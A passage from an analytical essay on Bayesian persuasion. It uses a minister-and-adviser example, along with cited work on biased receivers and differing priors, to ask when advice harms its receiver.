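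Her conduct puts some limits on what her prior could have been. With even stakes, her plan to reject the project shows that her prior was at most 1/2. Her approval after a favourable report shows that it was at least 1/3, if she understood the report and updated correctly. A prior of 0.3 would have risen only to 0.46, so she should still have rejected the project. If 0.3 is the prior she remembers, either her memory is wrong or she over-read the report, and the assessor can ask her which. For any prior between 1/3 and 1/2, her expected gain, judged by that prior, is between 0 and 0.25.

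The adviser's conduct doesn't show what the adviser believed. An adviser who only wants approval does best with the highest false-favourable rate that still persuades the minister. That rate is 2/3 whether the adviser privately gives the project a one-in-ten or a nine-in-ten chance. If the adviser left no forecast, email or note from before the report, an assessor has little evidence for the figure of 0.1 besides the adviser's word.

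## Judging by the receiver's own prior

An assessor could judge the advice by the minister's prior, the belief of 0.4 she held before receiving it. By this test, advice she understood correctly cannot have harmed her, regardless of what the adviser wanted or how they designed the report. This follows from a theorem with a short proof.

Write p for her prior. After report s she takes the action a(s) that is best by her posterior. Her posterior for each state is proportional to p(θ)π(s|θ), so with those weights a(s) does at least as well as any other action open to her, including her default a₀:

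Σ p(θ) π(s|θ) u(a(s), θ) ≥ Σ p(θ) π(s|θ) u(a₀, θ)

Both sums run over the states. We then add these inequalities over all the reports she might receive. The left side becomes her expected payoff with the advice. The right side becomes the expected payoff of her default action, because the probabilities of the reports add up to one in each state. G(p) is the left side minus the right, so it cannot be negative.

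Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and may set a different tax regime in each US state. It must do at least as well as with one national regime, since it could choose that regime in every state. The minister likewise chooses separately after each report, and she could choose rejection after every one.

Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 note for the theorem, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Savage with a proof in 1954 and extends the result to evidence that shifts a person's probabilities without making anything certain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result: if adding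 noise to one experiment would turn it into another, every Bayesian does at least as well with the original. Receiving no evidence is the extreme case, in which the noise has removed all the information.

### How little the adviser has to leave her

The adviser, who only wants approval, does best with x at 2/3, the highest rate at which a favourable report still persuades the minister. At that rate, a favourable report brings her posterior to exactly 0.5, which leaves her indifferent. By the usual convention in this literature, an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. An adviser who doubted this could set x slightly lower. A report that brought her posterior to 0.571 would persuade her no better, and the adviser would have to give up some approvals of bad projects to produce it.

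Her gain is 0.4 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 0. By her prior, in 100 cases like this one she approves 40 good projects and 40 bad ones, and rejects 20 bad ones. A perfect report (x = 0) would have given her a gain of 0.4. Her gain falls steadily as x rises, and the adviser's best choice is the value of x at which it reaches zero.

So an adviser who hands over a perfect report and one who keeps the whole benefit of the evidence both pass. A gain of zero also leaves no room for error. With x at 1/2, the true false-favourable rate could be as high as 2/3 before the minister lost anything by her own prior. If the adviser sets x at 2/3, she loses if the true rate is any higher, or if she spends any effort reading the report. Since the theorem settles the answer whenever its conditions hold, an assessor who uses this test should spend the time checking whether they do.

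### When the report is not what she was told

Suppose the adviser claims that x is 0.1 when it is really 0.8. After a favourable report, the minister calculates a posterior of 0.4/0.46, or 0.870, and approves the project. Her true gain from the advice is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. She would lose the same amount by over-reading an honest report with x at 0.8. If she had known the true value of x, her posterior would have been 0.455 and she would have rejected the project, for a gain of zero.

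This calculation keeps her prior for the project but corrects her belief about the report. Without the correction, the test could never detect deception, because she expected to gain 0.34 given her own beliefs, including those about x. The theorem is about what a receiver can expect given her own beliefs. Ahmed and Salow illustrate it with a racing tip that the listener needn't think reliable, so long as she has some opinion of its reliability. To judge whether the receiver was harmed, an assessor has to replace her opinion of the report's reliability with its actual reliability. The assessor can respect her view of the project without accepting a number that the adviser made up.

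A lie about x does not always do harm in this sense. If the adviser claimed 0.1 and the truth was 1/2, the receiver would still gain 0.10 compared with silence. That is much less than the 0.34 the adviser led her to expect, but she would have approved if she had known the truth.

The adviser can also mislead her without saying anything false about any test. Suppose the adviser commissions two independent tests, each with a false-favourable rate of 1/2, and shows her a favourable result if there is one. A bad project then produces at least one favourable result three times in four. If she assumes there was only one test, she approves and her gain is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. So x should be the false-favourable rate of the whole procedure, including what the adviser would have done with an unfavourable result.

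If the same adviser has supplied many reports on similar projects, an assessor may be able to detect the misdescription without settling who was right about the projects. If x is 0.1, favourable reports should make up 46 percent of the total by the minister's prior and 19 percent by the adviser's. If x is 0.8, the shares are 88 and 82 percent. A file in which nearly every report is favourable is hard to reconcile with the claim that x is 0.1 under either prior.

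### Receivers who misread the evidence

People often depart from Bayes' rule even when they know exactly how a report works. They commonly under-react, ending up with a belief between their prior and the correct posterior. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* models this belief as a weighted average of the two with a fixed weight, and proves that no signal leaves such a receiver worse off than no persuasion would.

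Suppose a report makes her switch from her default to another action. Her new belief, an average of her prior and the correct posterior, must then favour that action over the default. An average of two beliefs can favour the new action only if at least one of them does. Her prior favoured the default, so the correct posterior must favour the new action, which means the evidence justified her switch.

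If a minister gives the correct posterior a weight of one half, a favourable report with x at 1/2 brings her only to 0.486, so she rejects and misses a gain of 0.10. She approves only if the correct posterior reaches 0.6, so an adviser who knows how she reacts has to set x no higher than 4/9. At 4/9 she gains 0.133, whereas a perfectly Bayesian minister would have received the report with x at 2/3 and gained nothing. Her stubbornness therefore helps her if the adviser knows about it, but such knowledge doesn't always help the receiver. In one of the paper's examples, with three possible actions, a receiver gets 0.30 from a sender who wrongly takes her for a Bayesian and 0.25 from one who knows her bias.

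The proof assumes that the two parties share a prior, that the receiver knows how the signal works, and that she hears one signal before she acts. The first assumption is unnecessary for this test because the argument uses only the receiver's prior. The result therefore also covers a minister who disagrees with her adviser, as long as the assessor computes her gain using her own prior of 0.4.

The limit to one signal matters more. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers who under-react to evidence and hear one signal after another. Such a receiver never rules anything out completely, so a sender can keep trying to persuade her after the evidence has settled the question. In their version of the prosecutor's case, an investigation has proved the defendant innocent, but the judge still thinks there is a one-in-eight chance of guilt. The prosecutor orders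 test after test, each with a small chance of wrongly pointing to guilt, and sometimes enough of these errors accumulate for the judge to convict.

The same thing could happen to the half-weight minister. After an unfavourable report with x at 4/9, the project is certainly bad, but she still gives it a 0.2 probability of being good. The adviser now orders another test, which is wrong one time in twenty. If it comes out favourable, her probability rises to 0.513 and she approves. This second test can only hurt her. It lowers her expected payoff from about 0.133 to 0.117, which is still better than with silence. Further tests could at most use up the rest of her gain. Azrieli and Das point out that when a state is false, such a receiver's expected belief in it never rises, so starting from 0.2 she has at most a 0.4 chance of ever reaching one half.

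Their theorems cover only the sender's gain, so the assessor has to work out the receiver's loss case by case. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, identifies the updating rules for which splitting information into stages never helps a sender. If the receiver follows a different rule, the assessor needs to know how often the adviser came back and in what order the reports arrived.

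Receivers have less protection if they count the same evidence twice, an error that psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. Suppose x is 0.8, and the adviser sends the minister two favourable reports based on the same test. Together they should raise her odds only from 2:3 to 5:6, which is not enough for her to approve. If she treats the reports as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.25 twice, reaches a probability of 0.510 and approves. Her gain is −0.08, although the adviser described the reliability of each report correctly.

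Azrieli and Das describe a result by Levy and colleagues (2022) that, with enough suitably correlated signals, a sender can get essentially any response from such a receiver. The minister's worst case is approving every project, which is worth −0.2 by her prior. The adviser could come close to this with 41 copies of a test that is favourable for 99 percent of bad projects. She would then approve all the good projects and 99 percent of the bad ones, which is worth −0.194.

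Wishful thinking can also harm a receiver by her own prior. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model a receiver who enjoys looking forward to a good outcome but finds it psychologically costly to move far from the correct posterior. They show that such a person acts like a Bayesian whose payoff u has become e^(ρu), where ρ measures how wishful she is. For the minister, rejection is then worth 1, and approval is worth e^ρ if the project is good and e^(−ρ) if it is bad. She approves once the correct posterior reaches

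1 / (1 + e^ρ)

With ρ at 0.2 this is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Without advice she still rejects, because 0.4 is too low. But now a report with x at 0.81 is good enough for her. It justifies a posterior of 0.451, which she inflates to 0.551, and her gain is 0.4 − 0.486 = −0.086. (G leaves out whatever pleasure she took in expecting success.)

Augias and Barreto apply the model to a broker paid a flat fee for each sale. The broker does best by telling the client only whether the return is above some cutoff. For a Bayesian client, the broker sets the cutoff so that the returns above it average zero. For a wishful client, the broker can always set it lower. This adds only negative returns, so the purchases the broker recommends lose money on average under the client's own prior.

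The same wishfulness protects people when they are urged to be cautious. Augias and Barreto also consider a health agency promoting a preventive treatment, which a wishful patient accepts only on stronger evidence than a Bayesian would need. An assessor who finds that a receiver was biased therefore still has to ask whether the bias made her act on evidence too weak to justify the action.

### Lost options and hidden costs

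The proof compares what the minister does after each report with her default action, so it holds only if she can still take the default. Suppose a ministry rule requires her to approve any project that gets a favourable report, and x is 0.8. She knows x, correctly arrives at 0.455 and would like to reject the project, but cannot. The report has left her 0.08 worse off without deceiving her.

The advice must also be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunity. With x at 1/2, the report is worth 0.10 to her, so a delay that loses her 0.15 leaves her worse off. If she had known both figures in advance and been able to refuse the report, she would have refused it. An assessor who finds a loss of this kind should look for the reason she didn't refuse. Perhaps the adviser concealed how long the study would take, or she had no power to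 stop it.

The act of finding out must also leave the facts unchanged. If news of the study drives up land prices and turns some good projects into bad ones, the minister's 0.4 is out of date by the time she reads the report. Suppose that, by her own reasoning, the figure should now be 0.3. If she overlooks the change and approves after a favourable report with x at 1/2, her gain is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05.

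Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for free and accurate information. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones, with the true position in the middle. You can buy a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if the position is odd, or another that pays $1 if it is even. Before you look, each bet has an even chance of winning, so neither is worth 60 cents. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. A glance leads you to buy the losing bet at every position, and you can know this before you look.

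If you knew exactly which three positions the glance had left open, you would pick the middle one and avoid the loss. The example assumes that people can have evidence without knowing precisely what it is, which Ahmed and Salow admit is controversial. Something similar might happen to a minister who cannot tell whether an adviser's "promising" differs from last month's "fairly promising", but to show this, an assessor would need to know a great deal about how the minister read those words.

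The theorem also assumes that she maximises expected payoff, and many people don't. Offered $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, most take the certain million. Yet most prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with both preferences can first learn whether the draw falls in the 11 percent of cases where her choice matters. If it does, the two problems become the same choice, so in one of them she will be willing to take the option she originally rejected. Judged by her original preferences, she would have done better not to find out. Whether such preferences are rational is disputed, but an assessor who defers to the minister's beliefs must also decide whether to defer to her attitude to risk.

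### Why her approval afterwards settles nothing

If the minister is asked after the report whether she is glad of the advice, she will say yes, because under her posterior of 0.571 approving has an expected payoff of +0.143, compared with 0 for rejecting. She would not have approved unless her posterior favoured it, so she was certain to give this answer once the adviser had persuaded her, whether or not the advice was good for her.

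| How she came to approve | Her belief at that point | Value she puts on approving | Gain from advice at her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, x = 1/2 | 0.571 | +0.143 | +0.10 |
| Honest report, x = 2/3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser claims x = 0.1, truth is 0.8 | 0.870 | +0.739 | −0.08 |
| Two reports from one test, x = 0.8, counted as independent | 0.510 | +0.020 | −0.08 |
| Wishful reading of an honest report, x = 0.81 | 0.551 | +0.102 | −0.086 |

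The receiver is most enthusiastic in the case where the adviser lied to her, because overstating a report's reliability makes her more confident as well as more likely to act.

In Ahmed and Salow's variant of the clock, you see the hand for slightly longer when its position is odd, but you don't notice the difference, so a glance always leaves you thinking that odd is more likely. You will therefore want to buy the bet on odd whatever the truth is. Before you look, buying it gives you an even chance of winning 40 cents or losing 60, which is a bad bet. Knowing in advance that you will later approve of the purchase gives you no reason to think better of it now.

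A related mistake is to put the receiver's posterior into the formula for G, when the formula should use her belief from before the report. With q at 0.571 and x at 1/2, the gain comes out as +0.357, but this counts the favourable report twice, since the report has already raised her belief from 0.4 to 0.571.

Asking her afterwards can still be useful if the question gives her new information. If the minister in the third row learns that x was really 0.8, she will work out that her belief should have been 0.455 and withdraw her approval. If she stands by her decision after learning how the adviser produced the advice, that is some evidence that nobody misled her about how it was produced, but not that her prior was reasonable, since she is still reasoning from that prior.

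### Whether her own prior deserves this authority

The main argument for judging by her prior is that the decision was hers. She had read the files, she was responsible for the result, and nobody had appointed the assessor to correct her opinions. If she overlooked no evidence in the record, an assessor may have little reason to substitute a different prior. Judging by her prior also avoids having to separate her beliefs from her stakes.

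One reply is that her authority over the decision doesn't extend to the facts. She can largely decide how much a successful project is worth to her, but not whether this project will succeed. A person can have every right to make a bet and still be wrong about the odds, and we don't normally think that her confidence made the loss any smaller. This reply shows that her prior could be wrong, but not that the adviser's 0.1 or the assessor's own figure is right.

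Respecting her judgement also means using the prior she held before the adviser first tried to influence her, updated on any real evidence she has received since. Suppose that six months before the report she gave the project a probability of 0.2, and that an attractive brochure from the adviser, containing no evidence, raised this to 0.4. Judged from 0.4, the report with x at 1/2 was worth +0.10 to her. Judged from 0.2, the brochure and the report together were worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.20. Without the brochure, a favourable report would have raised her probability only to 1/3, and she would have rejected the project. If an assessor accepts whatever she believed just before the final piece of advice, an adviser can pass the test by shifting her beliefs without evidence beforehand.

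A more serious objection is that the test finds no harm when a sender deliberately exploits what he takes to be the receiver's mistake. The adviser thinks the project has a one-in-ten chance, designs the report with x at 2/3, and expects the minister to lose 0.5 by relying on it. Judged by her own prior, she is not harmed. Augias and Barreto wrote their broker example partly to explain why some financial advisers profit from their clients' mistaken beliefs, and why some firms seem to specialise in misconduct towards such clients. In their model the client's mistake is in how he reads the report, so a test by his prior does detect the loss.

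Judging by the receiver's own prior would not detect the harm if the receiver had been optimistic from the start. Suppose the wishful minister has a prior of 0.4 and a Bayesian minister has a prior of 0.45. Without advice, both reject. Given the report with x at 0.81, both approve if it is favourable and reject if it is not. They make the same decisions and so get the same payoffs, whatever the truth is. Yet when each is judged by their own prior, the wishful minister has lost 0.086 and the Bayesian has gained about 0.005. The only difference is that the wishful minister read the report too hopefully, while the Bayesian was more hopeful before it arrived. If the chance of success is really 0.4, the adviser has made them both worse off by the same amount.

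Defenders of the test can reply that the adviser's opinion of the minister's prior has no special authority either. The adviser may be mistaken, in which case the minister has gained from an attempt to exploit her. That attempt is a reason to complain about the adviser's conduct, which an assessor can examine by asking what the adviser expected to happen to her. I think this reply works when the two still disagree after seeing all the evidence and neither can fault the other's reasoning.

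Judging by the receiver's own prior works much less well if she never based that prior on the evidence. Suppose her prior is 0.4, but the ministry's files show that only one comparable project in ten succeeds, and she can give no reason why this one should do better. Then it is hard to call 0.4 her judgement of the evidence, and most of the reason for deferring to it is gone.

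## Judging by the sender's prior, and whether the advice was given in good faith

If the ministry's files show that only one comparable project in ten succeeds, the adviser's prior of 0.1 fits them better than the minister's 0.4, and an assessor may want to use it to judge how much the minister gained. The adviser's prior could also help an assessor decide whether the adviser dealt fairly with her, even if the number was wrong, because it is what the adviser expected when handing over the report.

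### Why better evidence can leave her worse off

The minister approves once her posterior reaches 1/2. Her odds are always six times the adviser's, so at that point the adviser's posterior is 1/7. If the adviser were deciding for her, with her payoffs, the adviser would not approve until the adviser's own posterior reached 1/2, when hers would be 6/7. So if a report leaves her posterior between 1/2 and 6/7, she approves a project that the adviser thinks she should reject.

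| False-favourable rate x | Minister's posterior after a favourable report | Adviser's posterior | Her gain by her own prior | Her gain by the adviser's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.400, rejects | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.455, rejects | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.500, approves | 0.143 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.571, approves | 0.182 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| 1/9 | 0.857, approves | 0.500 | +0.33 | 0 |
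| 0 (perfect) | 1, approves | 1 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

The reports become more informative down the table. The minister's gain never falls when it is calculated with her own prior. But it drops by 0.5 under the adviser's prior as soon as the report is good enough to persuade her, and it doesn't return to zero until x falls to 1/9.

Iqbal and Rainforth give the exact condition under which this can happen. They consider an experimenter who chooses what data to collect, while somebody else acts on the data by a fixed rule. For each posterior belief b the experimenter might reach, let r(b) be the loss the experimenter then expects from the action the rule selects. Suppose there are finitely many states, the experimenter's prior gives every state positive probability, and the experimenter's posterior determines the action. Then more informative data never raise the expected loss if and only if r is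 concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph.

The proof in one direction uses the facts that blurring an experiment averages its posteriors and that a concave function's value at an average of points is at least the average of its values at those points. For the other direction, suppose the graph dips below such a line. Iqbal and Rainforth construct a coarse experiment that sometimes produces a posterior in the dip, and a finer one that replaces this posterior with the two at the ends of the line, where the expected loss is higher on average.

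The minister fits the condition because the adviser's posterior determines hers. Counting a loss as a negative payoff,

r(b) = 0 if b < 1/7, and 1 − 2b if b ≥ 1/7

At b = 1/7, r(b) jumps from 0 to 5/7, so it is not concave. With x at 1/2, the adviser starts at b = 0.1, where r is zero, and expects to move to 0 with probability 0.45 or to 2/11 with probability 0.55. The line joining the points on the graph at b = 0 and b = 2/11 has height 0.55 × 7/11 = 0.35 at b = 0.1, which is the loss in the table. If the adviser decided for her, approval would start at b = 1/2. Then r(b) would be the smaller of 0 and 1 − 2b, which is concave, so no free report could do damage.

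When the condition fails, some extra evidence would hurt, but a particular report may still help, as the perfect one does here. An assessor therefore has to calculate the gain from the report the minister actually received.

The protection that *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* establishes for the half-weight minister holds only when the effect on her is judged by her own prior. Judged by the adviser's prior, she loses 0.30 from the report with x at 4/9, so under-reacting to evidence doesn't restore the guarantee.

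### The politician and the bureaucrat

The bureaucrat in Alonso and Câmara's example has no threshold to cross, since he adjusts his effort a to whatever benefit θ he expects. We can rewrite his payoff to show what a wrong estimate costs him:

θa − a²/2 = θ²/2 − (θ − a)²/2

He has no control over the first term. The second, his loss from misjudging θ, is half the square of the gap between his effort and the true benefit. His effort is 1.7 without information. Once the politician's test has shown whether θ is 1.5, his effort is 1.5 if it is and 1.833 if it isn't.

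| True benefit θ | Bureaucrat's prior | Politician's prior | Loss from misjudging θ, no information | Loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Average by the bureaucrat's prior | | | 0.0550 | 0.0417 |
| Average by the politician's prior | | | 0.2125 | 0.2958 |

The test gives him a gain of 0.0133 judged by his own prior and a loss of 0.0833 judged by the politician's, and the last two rows account for both. Full disclosure would have given him a gain by either prior, 0.055 by his own and 0.2125 by the politician's. Alonso and Câmara don't report these welfare figures, which are calculated from the priors and payoffs in their example.

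The test looks harmful by the politician's prior because the two estimates move further apart if θ turns out not to be 1.5. The politician would then lower the estimate of the average benefit from 1.1 to 1.056, while the bureaucrat raises his from 1.7 to 1.833. Iqbal and Rainforth divide an experimenter's expected loss into the loss that would remain if the experimenter chose the action and an "incompatibility cost" that arises because somebody else chooses it. By the politician's prior, the test would reduce the first part by 0.009, but it would raise the incompatibility cost from 0.180 to 0.272 because the estimates move further apart in nine cases out of ten. The net effect is the loss of 0.083.

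The politician could choose silence, the test or full disclosure, and picked the only option that left the bureaucrat worse off, judged by the politician's own prior. That option also had the highest expected effort.

### When the adviser is the optimist

Now suppose the adviser's prior is 0.7 and everything else stays the same. The adviser still wants approval and still sets x at 2/3. The minister's gain is 0.7 − 0.3 × 2/3 = +0.5 by the adviser's prior and zero by her own. The adviser thinks the minister's default of rejecting the project is a mistake, and that approving it outright would be worth 0.4 to her. The report is worth more than that because it also identifies a third of the bad projects.

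Judging by an optimist's prior can make useful evidence look harmful. Suppose that after a favourable report with x at 2/3, the minister can get an independent second opinion, which is positive for 60 percent of good projects and 40 percent of bad ones. If it is positive, her posterior rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and she approves the project. If it is negative, her posterior falls to 0.4 and she rejects it. The second opinion raises her total gain from 0 to 0.08 by her own prior, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.34 by the optimist's, because she now rejects projects that the optimist still thinks are probably good. An assessor who used the optimist's prior would have to conclude that an adviser helped her by hiding the second opinion.

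An optimist can also respond to a receiver's doubts by giving her the evidence she wants. Iqbal and Rainforth simulate a manufacturer who inspects a batch of goods before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer thinks good batches are rarer than the manufacturer does, suspects four of the batch's 16 zones, and accepts only if she is at least 80 percent sure that the batch is good. When the manufacturer inspected as if it would make the decision itself, it usually stopped early, and the consumer accepted fewer than 1 percent of batches. A policy trained on the consumer's rule made 96 percent of its first five inspections in the suspected zones. The manufacturer's average loss, which counts wrong decisions and the units destroyed in testing, was 0.265 under this policy and 0.648 when it inspected as if deciding for itself. Both figures use the manufacturer's prior and payoffs,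 so they don't measure how the consumer fared.

### Which way the sender expects her to move

In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove that when two people openly disagree, under certain conditions, each expects new evidence to move the other's estimate, on average, towards their own prior. Each also expects a more informative experiment to move it further. The running case meets these conditions, so the pessimistic adviser should expect the report to make the minister less optimistic on average, even though the adviser wants approval.

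When x is 1/2, the adviser whose prior is 0.1 sees a 55 percent chance that the minister's belief will rise to 0.571 and a 45 percent chance that it will fall to zero. The adviser therefore expects her posterior to average 0.314, below her prior of 0.4. With a perfect report, the adviser would expect it to average 0.1, the adviser's own prior. The optimist, whose prior is 0.7 and who uses an x of 2/3, expects it to average 0.45.

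So the pessimistic adviser can truthfully claim to have expected the report to bring her closer to the adviser's view. That is a poor defence, because the adviser also expected her to lose 0.35. The report lowers her belief on average, but it changes her decision only when it raises her belief. If her belief falls to zero, she rejects the project, as she would have done without the report. If it rises to 0.571, she approves the project.

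The theorem requires the states to lie on a scale, with one person giving relatively more weight to the higher of any two states. The possible reports must also have an order, so that better reports are relatively more likely in higher states. These conditions always hold with two states but can fail with three, as they do in the politician's test. The two priors meet the first condition, because the ratio of the bureaucrat's probability to the politician's rises from 0.12 to 4 to 10 as θ increases. But the report "not 1.5" covers both the lowest benefit and the highest, so neither report counts as the better one. The politician, whose own estimate is 1.1, can therefore expect the test to raise the bureaucrat's estimate from 1.7 to 1.8. If a sender has combined the best and worst cases in a single report, an assessor should ask why.

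### The duty to warn the other party

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) discusses whether the sender acted properly, given what the sender believed. Ann and Bill each own an asset that will pay a dollar in a year. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the stock market will rise by more than ten percent, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They trade, so that she collects both dollars if it does and he collects both if it doesn't. Each expects to gain a third of a dollar. Ann then asks her father about the deal. He doubts that she is acting in good faith, because if she trusts her own belief, she must think that Bill will lose a third of a dollar on average, so she should have told him not to trade.

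Gayer and colleagues turn this into a criterion, unanimity Pareto. It has two parts:

1. Everyone whose payoff the change affects prefers it under their own beliefs.
2. Under each of those people's beliefs, everyone else affected gains too.

The ordinary Pareto criterion, which requires that nobody objects and somebody gains, is close to the first part alone. With n people, an assessor has to make n² comparisons, pairing each person's payoffs with every person's probabilities.

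In their example of a deal that fails, Ada is an entrepreneur who thinks her company has a 90 percent chance of success, and Babbage runs a venture capital fund and thinks the chance is 30 percent. He would invest $1 million for half the profit. If the company succeeds it will be worth $10 million, so he stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million. The deal is good for him if the probability of success is above about 18 percent. Ada invests no money, but she will have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Babbage is glad to have her in the market, but if she were his daughter he would tell her not to do it.

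Gayer and colleagues don't say what Ada's three years are worth to her. If they were worth $2 million and she were neutral about risk, her half of the profit would be worth $4.05 million by her belief and $1.35 million by Babbage's. He would be funding what he considers a bad decision for her. If the three years were worth nothing to her, the deal would pass, because she would gain at any probability of success above zero.

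The minister's case requires four comparisons. Suppose the adviser earns 1 if the minister approves, and x is 1/2. The adviser gains 0.55 by the adviser's own prior and 0.70 by the minister's. The minister gains 0.10 by her own prior but loses 0.35 by the adviser's, so the report fails. If x were 0.1, the report would narrowly pass, because she would gain 0.34 by her own prior and 0.01 by the adviser's. But the adviser's expected earnings would fall to 0.19, compared with 0.70 from the adviser's best report, which sets x at 2/3.

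An adviser with a prior of 0.7 passes easily when x is 1/2, since the minister then gains 0.55 by the adviser's prior. When x is 2/3, this adviser fails only because her gain by her own prior is exactly zero and the criterion requires a positive gain. A slightly lower x would make it positive. The politician's test fails more seriously. The politician expects the bureaucrat to lose, and the bureaucrat sees no gain for the politician because he expects his effort to average 1.7 with or without the test.

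### What a warning would have changed

Ann's father wants her to warn Bill. Whether a similar warning would help the minister depends on what she already knows. In the running case, the minister has heard that the adviser's probability is 0.1 and hers is still 0.4, so a warning would only repeat what she has heard. The remaining complaint is that the adviser makes money from what the adviser considers her mistake.

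The complaint would be stronger if the adviser had hidden the prior of 0.1, because knowing it might have made her suspect that she had missed something. She wouldn't have had to adopt the adviser's view completely, because with x at 1/2 any prior below 1/3 would have led her to reject the project even after a favourable report. An assessor can ask her whether the adviser's opinion would have lowered her prior that far, but after a failure she has an obvious reason to say yes.

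Unanimity Pareto would also disadvantage the minister if it were used as a rule about which reports an adviser may hand over. Suppose the only test available has x at 1/2. To satisfy the rule, the pessimistic adviser would have to withhold the test from a minister who understands it, wants it and expects to gain 0.10 from it. Giving her the test along with a frank opinion ("in your place I would still reject") seems fairer to her, even though the adviser expects it to leave her worse off.

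How much the adviser owes her also depends on the adviser's role. Gayer and colleagues acknowledge that Ann's father sets a rather high moral standard, and many people would think it too high for strangers trading shares. It is a more ordinary standard for someone the minister pays for advice. For financial markets, Gayer and colleagues concentrate on the weaker no-betting test, which doesn't require anyone to know what the parties believe.

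### Fanatics, pessimists and false statements of belief

An adviser who sincerely holds an extreme belief can meet all of these conditions. Suppose the adviser is 95 percent certain that the project is good, but the ministry's files, which the adviser has never opened, show that one in ten projects succeeds. With x at 1/2, the minister gains 0.925 by the adviser's prior and 0.10 by her own, so the report passes unanimity Pareto, but she loses 0.35 by the success rate in the files.

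Judging by the sender's prior alone can even excuse a lie. If the fanatic claims that x is 0.1 when it is really 0.8, the minister approves almost everything, and by the fanatic's prior the minister gains 0.91. Unanimity Pareto does not excuse this lie, because it also requires the minister to gain by her own prior, and by that prior she loses 0.08 given the true x.

A pessimist who is mistaken has the opposite problem. Suppose that 40 percent of projects like this one succeed, so that the minister was right and the adviser's 0.1 was wrong. Her expected gain from the report with x at 1/2 is then 0.10, yet the adviser fails the good-faith test. The adviser expected to profit from her loss and helped her by accident. (How an assessor could find out whether the 0.1 was accurate is a matter of comparing forecasts with outcomes.)

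These cases show why the sender's prior is a poor measure of harm unless there is independent support for it. Suppose the minister receives the same report, with x at 1/2, from either an adviser whose prior is 0.1 or one whose prior is 0.7, and the second tells her no more about the project than the first. She makes the same decisions and gets the same payoffs either way, but the computed gain changes from −0.35 to +0.55 because the advisers' priors differ. An adviser's prior is good evidence about how the adviser treated her, and it can serve that purpose even if it is inaccurate, as long as it is sincere.

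An adviser's stated prior is also easy to fake. With x at 1/2, an adviser who claims any prior above 1/3 will appear to have expected the minister to gain, and the report's design does not show whether the claim is true. Choices that put the adviser's own money at stake are more informative. Suppose that after a favourable report the adviser could swap the approval fee of 1 for a payment of 3 if the project turns out to be good. The expected value of that payment is 0.55 to an adviser who started at 0.1 and 1.71 to one who started at 0.4. Keeping the flat fee would therefore cast doubt on an adviser's claim to have started at 0.4, though a dislike of risk or a need for cash could also explain the choice.

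### Models that assume the sender is right

Some economic models settle the matter by assumption. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) describes a company that asks a sustainability consultant whether to continue a project. The company gets a payoff of 1 for continuing a profitable project or terminating a loss-making one, and 0 otherwise. The consultant wants sustainable projects to continue and unsustainable ones to stop. Both know that 65 percent of projects are sustainable and 40 percent are profitable. In the example, sustainable projects are more likely to be profitable, but the company treats the two features as unrelated. The last column of the table shows a variation in which sustainable projects are less likely to be profitable.

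| Project | Correct probability | Company's belief | Correct probability if the relation is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable and profitable | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Sustainable and loss-making | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Unsustainable and profitable | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Unsustainable and loss-making | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Without advice, the company terminates the project, for a payoff of 0.6. The consultant's best policy is to recommend continuing every sustainable project and 93 percent of the unsustainable but profitable ones. This raises the company's payoff to 0.643 when judged by the consultant's prior, but leaves it at 0.6 when judged by the company's own belief. A company that understood the relation would also have ended up with 0.6, because the consultant could then have persuaded it with a recommendation that revealed less about profit.

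Senkov and Kerman use the consultant's prior to calculate the company's payoff because they assume that a correct prior exists and that the consultant holds it. They show that the company's mistake can also hurt it. The mistake helps if and only if it makes the company underestimate how often its interests agree with the consultant's. In the reversed case, the company overestimates this probability as 0.47 when it is actually 0.35. The consultant then does best by recommending that the company continue all profitable sustainable projects and two-thirds of loss-making sustainable ones. The company still expects a payoff of 0.6, but under the correct probabilities it gets 0.5, which is less than it would get without advice.

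Using the sender's prior is reasonable here because the company has made a specific mistake. It knows both overall shares but has wrongly multiplied them together, as a count of past projects by profitability and sustainability would show. An assessor with such a count for a real company could justify using the consultant's figures without mentioning that they were the consultant's. The adviser's 0.1 has no comparable support when the minister has read the same files and they don't settle the question.

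### What financial advisers must have a basis for

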